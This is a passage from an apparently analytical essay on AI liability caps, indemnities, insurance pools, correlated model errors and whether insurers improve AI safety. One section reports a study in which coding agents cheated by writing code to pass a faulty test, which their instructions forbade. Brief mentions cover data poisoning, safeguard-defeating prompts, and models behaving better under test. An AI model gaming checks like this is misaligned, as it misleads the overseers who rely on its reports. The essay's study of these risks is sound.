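The uncapped indemnities in Anthropic's IPO filing, which Sellers reported, could be expensive even if they cover only copyright. If 2,000 deployers each owed $1 million because the model had reproduced the same protected images in their advertisements, Anthropic would owe $2 billion, since the usual cap of a year's fees would not apply. If it has also given some large customers broader indemnities, the faulty update could cost it much more than the $120 million that standard caps would allow. A mutual would need to read those contracts before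 setting Anthropic's premium.

Some indemnities protect the provider. OpenAI's 2025 terms required business customers to indemnify it against claims arising from applications they built with its models. If a bank's customer sued OpenAI over the bank's chatbot, OpenAI could require the bank to cover the claim.

### Contribution between defendants

A deployer may also have a claim for contribution, which does not depend on the contract. Contribution lets a defendant that has paid more than its share of the damages recover the excess from another company liable for the same harm.

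Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose, her injuries are worth $1 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the blame to the provider and 30% to the pharmacy. In some states she can collect the full amount from the pharmacy, which can then seek $700,000 from the provider. In others each defendant pays only its own share, so the pharmacy owes her $300,000 and she has to collect the rest from the provider.

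Contribution is available only if the provider is liable to the person who was harmed. In the refund example, the provider usually is not liable, because the economic loss rule protects it from claims by the deployers' customers. A provider that has already settled with the patient in good faith is generally safe from contribution claims too.

The pharmacy's contract with the provider may also limit what it can recover. Liability caps often apply to any claim related to the service, and a court might read that wording to include contribution claims. If the cap equaled the $60,000 the pharmacy had paid in fees, the pharmacy could then recover at most that much of the $700,000. The patient never signed the contract, so the cap does not limit what she can win by suing the provider directly. Her choice of defendant could therefore decide which company bears most of the loss.

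Federal law is even less helpful to deployers. In two 1981 cases, the Supreme Court refused to allow contribution under the antitrust laws (*Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials*) or under the main federal law on job discrimination (*Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers*). A landlord that has paid renters cannot use contribution to make RealPage share the cost, and an employer that lost an age discrimination case probably could not use it against Workday. Both would have to rely on whatever their contracts promised.

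### One deployer's $1 million

One of the 2,000 deployers in the $2 billion example is a furniture retailer whose chatbot made promises that left it owing customers $1 million. Of that, $600,000 is for customers who took legal action, and the retailer refunded the other $400,000 without dispute. It paid the provider $60,000 in fees over the year, and its insurance policy excludes AI.

| Terms that apply | Provider pays | Retailer bears |
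|---|---|---|
| Standard terms, but no breach by the provider | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Standard terms, and the retailer proves a breach | $60,000 | $940,000 |
| A negotiated cap of five times the yearly fees, and a breach | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| An uncapped indemnity for customers' legal claims, with the standard cap on other losses, and a breach | $660,000 | $340,000 |
| An uncapped indemnity for every loss from a faulty answer | $1,000,000 | $0 |

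The second row is the best outcome the retailer can expect under standard terms, and its legal fees could easily exceed the $60,000 it could recover. A copyright indemnity would not help, because nobody is accusing the retailer of infringement. If the retailer had instead owed the $1 million for copied images in its advertisements, the indemnity would have required the provider to pay all of it, plus the cost of the defence.

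In the fourth row, how much the retailer recovers depends on the wording of the indemnity. Most indemnities cover claims by third parties, which may not include refunds the retailer paid voluntarily. A retailer that offers refunds could therefore recover less than one that waits for customers to sue.

Without the AI exclusion, the retailer would pay a $100,000 retention and its insurer would pay the other $900,000. The insurer could then take over the retailer's claim against the provider, but the same $60,000 cap would apply. Caps therefore leave losses with deployers' insurers as well as with deployers, which gives insurers another reason to exclude AI.

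The customers may bear some of the loss. If the retailer had only $300,000 and no other creditors, the customers would receive 36 cents of each dollar they were owed, even after the provider paid its $60,000.

### The case for the caps

Providers can make a reasonable case for these terms. A provider that charges $60,000 a year for access to a model does not know whether the customer will use it to suggest paint colours or to promise five-year warranties. If the provider were liable for every loss, it would have to raise prices for everyone, and customers with harmless uses would subsidise those with risky ones.

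The deployer can also prevent many losses cheaply. The retailer, for instance, could have required an employee to approve any refund above $200. If the provider had agreed to pay for every mistake, the retailer would have had less reason to require that approval. Software and cloud companies have used similar caps for decades, and their customers are businesses that can read a contract and buy insurance for losses above the cap.

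The argument about price is weaker than it looks for an accident like the faulty update. At the 1% yearly chance assumed earlier, full liability would cost the provider an average of $10,000 a year per deployer. Adding that to each deployer's bill would raise it by a sixth, which many would probably accept. The provider would have more trouble finding $2 billion in the year of the accident. Offering to take on full liability would also attract careless deployers, who would benefit most from it.

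The argument about insurance depends on deployers being able to buy it, and AI exclusions are making that harder. The retailer also could not have tested an update that the provider installed without asking. A fairer contract might set a much higher cap for losses caused by the provider's own changes, as long as the deployer limited what its chatbot could promise. But a small retailer cannot negotiate such a contract, and another large provider would probably set a similar cap.

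### What a pool of providers would pay the retailer

With standard caps, the five-member mutual would pay only $20 million after the faulty update. That is $10,000 per deployer, or 1% of the retailer's loss. The pool does not cover the $940,000 that the retailer cannot recover from the provider, and a larger fund would not change that.

The members could change this by raising the caps in their contracts. If each provider accepted liability of up to $1 million per deployer, the provider at fault would owe $2 billion. The mutual would pay $1.9 billion of that after the $100 million retention. Premiums would have to rise to match, and the members would probably pass the cost on to deployers.

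The pool could instead insure the deployers directly, much as Afroze proposes, and pay them whether or not the provider had broken its contract. The pool would then have to check thousands of refund records and decide how much of each loss came from the update and how much from a deployer's bad instructions.

Under either change, providers would take on $1.88 billion of losses that the courts would probably never make them pay. They might agree if customers demanded it, but so far customers have bought access on the existing terms. The AI LEAD Act's ban on unreasonable limits would put more pressure on providers, although courts would still have to decide whether a cap of one year's fees is unreasonable.

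## How correlated AI losses are and how much a pool can absorb

A pool that paid deployers directly would take on losses that tend to occur together. Even a pool that covered only the providers' own liability might have several members facing large claims at once. The amount of money either pool would need depends on how often this happens.

The usual measure is correlation, r, which is 0 when members' losses are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. Nobody has measured it for AI losses, but a formula shows how much it matters.

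### What adding members can do

Suppose a pool has n members. Each member's yearly loss has the same variance, s², which measures how widely the loss varies from year to year, and every pair of members has the same correlation, r. The variance of the average loss per member is then:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

This follows from the variance of the pool's total loss, which is the sum of n individual variances of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of members. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss. The square root of that variance, the standard deviation, measures the same variation in dollars.

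| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45s | 0.60s | 0.82s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.46s | 0.78s |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.45s | 0.77s |

In a pool of 100 members whose losses are uncorrelated, the average loss varies a tenth as much as a single member's. At a correlation of 0.2, it varies almost half as much, and adding a million more members would barely reduce that. The term (1 − r)/n represents bad luck particular to one member, which other members' good luck tends to offset, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The r term represents events that hit every member. New members are exposed to those events too, so adding them doesn't reduce this part of the variation.

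Large pools are sensitive to very small correlations. If 2,000 deployers each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, their total loss averages $20 million a year. The standard deviation of that total is about $4.5 million if the losses are unrelated, $20 million if the correlation between any two deployers' losses (r) is 0.01, and $89 million if r is 0.2.

An insurer could not work out how much money to hold from r alone, even if r were accurate. With a correlation of 0.2, there could be roughly a 1-in-500 chance each year that all 2,000 deployers lose $1 million each, or a 1-in-50 chance that about a third of them do. The average loss is the same, but the bad year costs $2 billion in the first case and about $640 million in the second. An insurer that planned only for the worst year in 250 would not account for the $2 billion loss.

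### Where the correlation comes from

The most obvious cause of correlated losses is deployers sharing a model. Trout and colleagues estimate that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many people found it sycophantic. A hurricane's wind speed gives insurers a rough idea of the damage, but Leung and colleagues point out that a faulty model has no obvious scale of severity.

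Different models can also share a weakness. An attacker might plant bad data that several providers use in training, or find a prompt that defeats every model's safeguards. A flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, could expose agents from many suppliers. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues add that providers rebuild and patch their systems quickly, which leaves less time for a hidden flaw to do damage.

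Court rulings are the remaining cause of correlated losses, and the one least connected to the technology. A ruling that chatbots are products, or that a liability cap of one year's fees is unenforceable, could expose every provider at once. Rulings usually apply to past conduct, so insurers could owe more on policies they had already sold. Trout and colleagues say unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

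| Cause of the losses | Pool of deployers | Pool of providers |
|---|---|---|
| One provider's model fails | Spreads the loss only if members use different providers | Spreads the loss, since only one member is at fault |
| Several models share a weakness | Helps little | Helps little |
| A ruling expands liability | Helps a little if members work in different states and industries | Helps little, since providers sell nationwide |

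A deployer pool can recruit customers of several providers, but most members will still depend on the market leader. If members' spending matched the provider shares Menlo Ventures reports, a failure at Anthropic would affect more than half of the pool's business. A provider pool handles that failure better, although it has few members and covers only what the provider legally owes. One advantage of Afroze's idea of putting vendors and deployers in the same pool is that a ruling that moved costs from deployers to providers would hurt some members but help others.

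The five-member mutual described earlier shows what happens when several providers are liable together. It has a $500 million fund and a $100 million retention for each provider at fault.

| Providers that each owe $2 billion in the same year | Cost to each of them | Cost to each other member |
|---|---|---|
| One | $480 million | $380 million |
| Two | $860 million | $760 million |
| All five | $2 billion | None left |

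The mutual offers good protection against one company's mistake, saving the liable provider $1.52 billion. But it doesn't help with a ruling that costs all five members the same amount, because each then pays what it would have paid alone.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call widespread reliance on one algorithm monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows how sensible companies can create a monoculture. In their model, two employers can rank job applicants with a shared algorithm or with their own independent judgement. The algorithm may be more accurate than either employer, and each may do better by using it whatever the other does. But if both use it, they make the same mistakes, and together they can hire weaker applicants than if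 neither had used it.

Something similar could happen with insurance. Suppose 2,000 deployers are choosing between two providers. Provider A's model has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs each of its deployers $1 million, and provider B's has a 1.2% chance. Every deployer would sensibly choose A, so together they would face a 1% chance a year of losing $2 billion. If half of them chose B instead, the average yearly loss would rise from $20 million to $22 million. But if the two failures were independent, the chance of losing the full $2 billion in one year would fall to about 1 in 8,300.

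An insurer would accept that exchange, but a deployer has no reason to pick the worse model for the insurer's benefit. The insurer could give the deployer a reason by charging A's customers more once it insured too many of them. Trout and colleagues recommend adding such a charge to premiums.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the models tend to fail together. With a correlation of 0.26 between the two failures, the chance of a $2 billion year would be about 1 in 340.

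### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The 0.26 figure comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026), which measured wrong answers, not expensive failures. The study tested 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. It recorded the models' answers and also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs that the model treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families.

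The lower correlation made surprisingly little practical difference. Both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within a family and 8.9% across families. With another type of probe, shared mistakes were slightly more common across families. The reason is that the number of shared mistakes also depends on how often each model is wrong. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is:

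p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.36 this rises to 4.2%, and at 0.26 it is 3.3%. But if the model from the other family accepts 15% of false claims, the figure at 0.26 rises to 4.3%. An insurer that offers a discount for using two providers should therefore also check the second model's error rate.

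Another November study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), found a much higher correlation, 0.59, between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. By the formula used for the table of pool sizes, 30 answers with that correlation contain about as much information as 1.65 independent answers. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.

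Two models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026) measures shared failures and shared wrong answers separately. An insurer can face correlated losses even when the wrong answers differ. If two airlines' chatbots invent different refund policies in the same week, both airlines still have to pay customers.

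Some evidence weakens the idea that AI models share particular gaps in knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked across 24 models for groups of questions that they tended to get right or wrong together, as one would expect if some models lacked the same piece of knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters in multiple-choice tests, and it depended on one small model. Very little remained after Ali removed the effect of that preference on guesses. The study does not rule out shared mistakes on questions that are hard for every model, because its method looks for differences between models.

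The most relevant test for the leading providers is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, but that range comes from earlier research, and errors also correlate when an event surprises everyone. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones may not be more varied, since earlier work cited by Gorbett and colleagues found that error correlation rises as models become more capable.

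### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems where one of the tests used to check the code was faulty. Agents could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

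When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Teams of 4 and 16 agents shared a file showing what each teammate had submitted and whether it was accepted. In these teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty, so they could not have been copying anyone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

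From the second round on, agents could also copy code that had passed the tests, including any that passed by cheating. The file showed them this code, labelled as accepted.

For insurers, the single sentence in the instructions may matter more than agents copying each other. Agents at different companies do not usually read each other's work, so a habit that spreads by copying would mostly stay within one deployer. But thousands of deployers might take their instructions from the same template. A badly chosen sentence in that template could cause similar losses at companies that use different models, and an insurer that tracked only its customers' model providers would miss the connection.

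### From wrong answers to dollars

None of these experiments measured losses. A wrong answer costs money only if somebody acts on it, and it becomes a liability claim only if the person harmed can sue. If two deployers use the same model but one requires an employee to approve every refund, the same error may cost only the other one money. Differences like this should make losses less correlated than the underlying errors.

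Rare failures may be correlated differently from common ones. The studies mostly count everyday mistakes, but insurers in a pool need to know about failures that affect thousands of companies in the same month. Two models might often get the same trivia wrong but never share a serious defect, or they might answer quite differently in ordinary use but be vulnerable to the same attack. It would therefore be a mistake to put 0.26 or 0.77 into the pooling formula and treat the result as a capital requirement.

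Backup models reduce some of the risk. Trout and colleagues say most application developers keep one from another provider ready to take over. A backup protects well against an outage but much less against plausible wrong answers, because nothing prompts the developer to switch.

Claims data would settle more of this than further tests of models, but Leung and colleagues found no published record of how losses had developed for any of the AI policies they studied. They suggest that a serious failure at a provider would prove them wrong about the danger of relying on a few models if it caused widespread losses without much disruption to insurance. The CrowdStrike outage was roughly such a failure for ordinary software, which is mildly reassuring.

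### How much money insurers have

The largest single property and liability policies cover a few billion dollars, mainly for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, according to Trout. Some companies combine several policies, and Trout puts the most any company can buy at about $20 billion, which he treats as the limit of commercial insurance. The shared schemes for shipowners and nuclear operators reach about $9 billion and $16.3 billion, but they would collect most of that from their members after an accident.

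US property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. Surplus is their assets minus what they expect to owe, so it is the money available for unexpected losses.

| AI loss | Compared with Trout's $20 billion limit | Share of US insurers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10% | 0.2% |
| $30 billion | 150% | 2.7% |
| $200 billion | 1,000% | 18% |

A $30 billion loss is small relative to the surplus, but the surplus also supports the country's home, car and business insurance. Trout roughly estimates that these insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover, or about 27 to 41 times their surplus, though elsewhere in the same paper he doubts that the multiple is much above ten. Insurers can promise more than they hold because most policyholders don't claim in the same year. The surplus is also divided among many companies, and an insurer that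 sold no AI policies would not help pay the claims of one that sold too many.

Trout's $20 billion limit applies to a single policyholder, so thousands of deployers could together claim more. If each of the 2,000 deployers bought a $25 million AI policy, insurers would have promised them up to $50 billion. Claims from the faulty update would use only a small part of that, but a worse failure could use much more. Low limits therefore protect an insurer only if it tracks how many of its customers depend on the same model. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb, with some strain, an AI catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars.

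The price of coverage is likely to become a problem before the supply of capital does. Suppose an insurer keeps $2 billion available for one shared failure, and investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, on top of what it earns in safe assets. Those returns would cost $160 million a year, or $80,000 for each of the 2,000 deployers, which is eight times a deployer's expected loss of $10,000. A deployer that pays its provider $60,000 a year would spend more on insuring the model than on using it. Leung and colleagues also conclude, without giving a calculation, that a premium large enough for the worst case is more than customers would pay.

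The price falls considerably if the same $2 billion can also support hurricane and earthquake cover, because those disasters are rarely related to a faulty model. A large reinsurer can use its capital this way, but a mutual that insures only AI companies cannot, so it would probably need to buy reinsurance from companies that cover many other risks.

### Government-run loss scenarios

Insurers could plan better if they knew how much they would owe after a particular failure. But a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, cited by CSIS, found that insurers collect little information on AI use when they sell a policy.

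Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the federal government run a yearly exercise to estimate AI losses, based on one it already runs for terrorism. In the terrorism exercise, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate their total losses and how much would fall on them, on other insurers and on the government's terrorism reinsurance. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury gives the exact location of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within a week.

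Most insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. By one estimate, more than 700 companies took part that year, while 57 firms joined a similar private exercise at Lloyd's in 2023. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. One modelled attack on nuclear plants caused losses of more than $240 billion, about 22% of US insurers' surplus.

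An AI version could use the faulty update as a scenario. The Treasury would name the type of model, the date of the update, the mistaken promises and the number of days before anyone noticed. Each insurer would count its affected customers, check which policies exclude AI, and add up its exposure under the rest. This would show in advance whether too many of its customers relied on one model. Trout and colleagues would also have insurers and modelling firms estimate the worst loss in 100 or 250 years, and track how many agents depend on the same providers, cloud companies and tools.

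Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be too large and unpredictable for this method, since one failure could set off others across the world. They reply that insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a cyberattack or an epidemic, whatever its cause, and that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001. They expect the method to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give little weight to the least plausible disasters.

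That last hope seems optimistic. Insurers can use a scenario to estimate how much an event would cost, but not how likely it is, and a fair premium depends on both. If the update would cost an insurer $360 million, the fair yearly premium for that risk is $3.6 million if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, and $360,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem. Trout and colleagues say these insurers were rating accident risks remarkably accurately by the 1970s despite having very little data, and credit much of this to thorough plant inspections by the insurers' engineers.

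## Whether insurance makes AI companies more careful

Supporters of compulsory AI insurance expect it to prevent some accidents as well as compensate victims, because insurers would inspect AI companies and charge the careless ones more. The obvious objection is moral hazard, which means that a company has less reason to prevent an accident it will not pay for.

### When insurance weakens care and when it adds to it

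Suppose a provider would legally owe the full $2 billion for the faulty update, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. For $5 million a year, it could halve that chance by trying every update on a few customers first. Without insurance, the trials cut its average liability by $10 million a year, so it pays for them. Now suppose an insurer covers everything above a $100 million retention and charges the same premium whatever the provider does. The trials then save the provider only $500,000 a year, so it will probably drop them.

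An insurer that could see the trials would cut the premium by $9.5 million, and the provider would run them again. But this only brings the provider back to where it was without insurance. To reduce harm overall, insurance has to correct an existing distortion in the provider's incentives. Trout builds his framework on this point, first looking for such distortions and then asking whether the insurer's monitoring, pricing and research would outweigh the moral hazard the policy creates.

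Overconfidence also distorts a provider's decisions, as inability to pay does. If the provider's executives put the chance of the faulty update at 0.1%, they will value the trials at $1 million and skip them. An insurer that puts the chance at 1% would still offer the $9.5 million discount, so the executives would run the trials without changing their minds about the danger. But they would not buy the policy voluntarily, because a fair premium is $19 million and they think the cover is worth $1.9 million. Trout suspects that this problem is common, because the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the risk.

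He expects insurers to do much better in some conditions than in others:

| | More likely to reduce harm | Less likely to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| People hurt | Strangers, who cannot punish the company by buying elsewhere | Customers, who can |
| Policyholders | A few large companies that the insurer can study closely | Thousands of small ones, each paying too little to justify an inspection |
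| Losses | Rare disasters, under policies with high limits | Frequent small losses, which the insurer can learn about from claims |
| Insurer | A specialist, ideally a mutual with the market to itself | General insurers competing for customers |
| Liability | Strict and clear, so that claims fall only if accidents do | Based on negligence, which leaves more room for legal manoeuvring |
| Timing | Harm that appears quickly | Harm that appears decades later, as with asbestos |

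In a crowded market, an insurer that makes a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival offering a lower premium, but a specialist with no competitors keeps the benefit of its safety work. The size of the policy also matters. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million.

By these criteria, the $2 billion update is a poor candidate, because it mainly hurts the provider's own customers. Insurers might still help a little, since deployers cannot easily judge a model's reliability and might trust a certificate from an insurer with money at stake.

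He relies more on economic theory than on measurement, and he does not estimate the size of these effects. Some of the studies he cites fit his argument. American drivers who let their insurers monitor them became about 30% safer, although they were already safer than average. Pollution insurance seems to do little good, and sometimes does harm, when leaks are small and frequent, but it has worked better for oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

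### The sceptics' case from cyber insurance

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. The market did grow. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that it did little to improve anyone's security. (Daniel Schwarcz is a law professor at the University of Minnesota.)

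Cyber insurers lacked data from the start, because companies rarely had to report attacks unless someone had stolen personal information. Insurers were also unprepared for changes in attackers' methods. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

Insurers were no better at judging individual customers. Most relied on long questionnaires, which a company could answer truthfully and still be easy to attack. For example, it might use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. A thorough technical inspection would have caught this, but an insurer that insisted on one risked losing the customer to a less demanding competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security paid about the same as one that did not.

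Lawyers have made insurers' data on attacks worse. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe how insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack. Some of these lawyers do not want anyone to record which defences were in place, because plaintiffs might obtain the record. This may save the insurer money on that claim, but it leaves the insurer without the evidence it would need to advise later customers.

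Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already made the broader argument that most of what people call regulation by insurance only repairs damage that insurance has caused. A retention, for instance, makes a company careful about the part of the loss it has not insured. Trout accepts some of this but thinks that even a small retention can change behaviour considerably. He also notes that Abraham and Schwarcz, like other sceptics, agree that specialised insurers can be quite effective.

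Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that each insurer gains when its own customers have fewer accidents, but that insurers as a group need risk to stay in business and so may not want to reduce it. Compulsory insurance would weaken this motive to preserve risk, since customers could not drop their coverage once they became safer.

Insurance can also change how courts and insurers' staff behave. Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, treats these effects as further forms of moral hazard. Courts may award more when they know a defendant is insured. Underwriters may charge too little for cover if the claims will arrive after they have moved to another job.

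### Trout's reply, and what the sceptics would do instead

The more optimistic view predates the AI debate. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in an article for the Cato Institute that insurers turn a vague threat of liability into specific precautions and supply know-how that their customers lack. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have recently begun to do this. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for intruders. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, in Tech Policy Press, also credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard.

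This is decent evidence that insurers can spread a safeguard once people know that it works. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change, because large software companies were promoting the same safeguard. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, insurers paid out only about 32% of their cyber premiums in claims. This shows only that they charged enough in total and excluded enough of the worst losses, which could be true even if no customer had become safer.

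Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government set rules before harm occurs. They want AI companies to report incidents and carry out audits and tests, and they praise California's SB 53, which makes large developers disclose their risks and safeguards. They admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. Their main worry is that relying on insurers will delay regulation. Congress did not order operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, about 20 years after California's first data breach law, partly because officials had expected insurers to collect the information.

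Trout also welcomes the California law. He thinks disclosure would make it harder for insurers and their customers to hide a damaging incident and give them more reason to prevent the next one.

### Nuclear safety after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is the best example for people who think insurance prevents accidents. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout credits insurers with much of the decline.

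American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers claims from the public, uses its engineers' inspections to set an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. According to Trout, this factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a mostly private industry safety index. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel 2023) also presents evidence that premiums are related to plant safety. The insurers can apparently recognise a dangerous plant, which cyber insurers mostly could not do with their customers, but the correlation does not show that the surcharge made any plant safer.

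The surcharge is probably too small to have made reactor owners much more careful. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour earns $1.2 million a day, so a one-day shutdown costs its owner more than the annual premium of about $1.1 million.

The more important change after Three Mile Island may have been the founding of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which does not sell insurance. Nuclear operators set it up in December 1979 to inspect each other's plants. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) counts more than 1,200 of these reviews. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president showed the companies' grades, from one to five, to their assembled chief executives, one of whom called this "management by embarrassment".

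INPO originally sent its plant evaluations to the whole industry. The reports were too tactful to be useful, because executives feared the consequences of blunt ones. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive said discussions became more candid.

The usual example of INPO's power is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, though the owner's board also faced a federal shutdown order as well as disapproval from the rest of the industry. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, resisted INPO's criticism through several evaluations. INPO then formed a panel of industry figures, whose harsh report led the board to push the company's top managers into early retirement. The new managers made the changes, and the plant improved. Before the board acted, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators were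 sleeping on duty.

The same difficulty affects the figures for the whole industry. American reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after the accident, especially at plants that had been most prone to them. Pressure from INPO on the worst performers could explain this pattern, but so could pressure from federal inspectors or a run of bad luck at some plants before 1979.

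Taylor and Wolak consider INPO a major cause of the improvement but list several others:

- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its oversight after the accident, and it often adopts INPO's standards as its own.
- Fewer companies ran the plants. There were 45 operators in 1995 and 25 by about 2012, so experienced operators took over plants from less experienced ones.
- New pricing rules and electricity markets made it more profitable to keep a reactor running without interruption.

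### Whether paying for each other's accidents made the difference

The history of nuclear power fits poorly with the theory that shared costs make companies watch each other. Insurers had covered reactors since 1958, and in 1975 Congress made reactor owners liable for part of the damage from each other's accidents. Yet the owners created nothing like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) until Three Mile Island frightened them in 1979.

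Nuclear plant owners feared that the public would turn against every plant. One chief executive told the others, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Shared premiums were a small part of that fear. Each owner owed only $5 million per reactor under the 1975 law, so a much larger bill might have had more effect.

Operators have since taken on more of each other's liability. Their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reinsures part of the pool that pays the public's claims. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) puts the mutual's share at 27.1% in 2019, or about $122 million of each $450 million policy. The mutual also considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums for damage to the plants, so a bad rating costs an operator money. But it began reinsuring the pool in 1999, after much of the improvement in safety had already happened.

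Trout observes that nearly all the prominent cases of insurers acting as effective regulators involve mutuals. That is encouraging, although scholars may be more likely to write about mutuals that worked. Sharing costs is not enough to make companies careful. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from funds like the one for American oil spills, which draws most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. Friedman's size-based formula for AI companies has much the same defect.

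Nuclear operators also had less to gain from taking risks. Taylor and Wolak note that price regulation limited operators' profits, and they worry that owners selling into open markets might keep a possibly unsafe reactor running when prices spike. AI providers constantly face a similar incentive, because releasing a model a month early may win customers from a competitor.

### What an insurer could inspect at an AI provider

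An AI insurer could hire people to attack a model or trick it into misbehaving, which is called red-teaming, and repeat the tests after every update. This is an advantage over nuclear insurers, which cannot cause a meltdown to study it. Trout thinks red-teaming is cheap enough to make up for some of the missing claims data. It works less well if a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use.

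The insurer could also inspect the company. To prevent an update that causes $2 billion in losses, the insurer would want to know whether the company tests changes on a small share of its traffic first, how fast it can restore the old version, and who can stop a release. An engineer could check these things in a few days, and the insurer would probably learn more from them than from a questionnaire about the company's commitment to safety.

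*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes basing premiums on a model's training compute, its results on capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys it. A developer whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give it a reason to be open. The insurer would reassess the policy after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. Ordinary updates would fall under routine monitoring, so a faulty one might never get a special review.

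It is hard for insurers to know which precautions deserve a discount. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system lacked access controls for their AI. Requiring such controls would probably be sensible, but the figure does not cover companies that had no breach. If 97% of those companies also lacked access controls, the finding would be no evidence that the controls help.

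Trout replies that insurers have set prices for poorly understood dangers before. A 1981 analysis of nuclear premiums inferred that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000, and a 1992 study of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. The insurers' accuracy may have been partly luck. Insurers charge more when they are unsure, so the high premiums may have reflected their uncertainty more than a good estimate of the danger.

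Even an accurate premium might not change the behavior of the richest companies much. At the prices insurers quoted to Trout, the $2 billion of coverage he wants to require would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic held so much cash before its stock market debut that $200 million is only about 0.15% of it. A 25% discount for excellent safety work would save at most $50 million, which is unlikely to persuade a leading provider to delay an important model. Trout argues that even crude premiums would discourage excessive activity, but premiums this small would do so only slightly.

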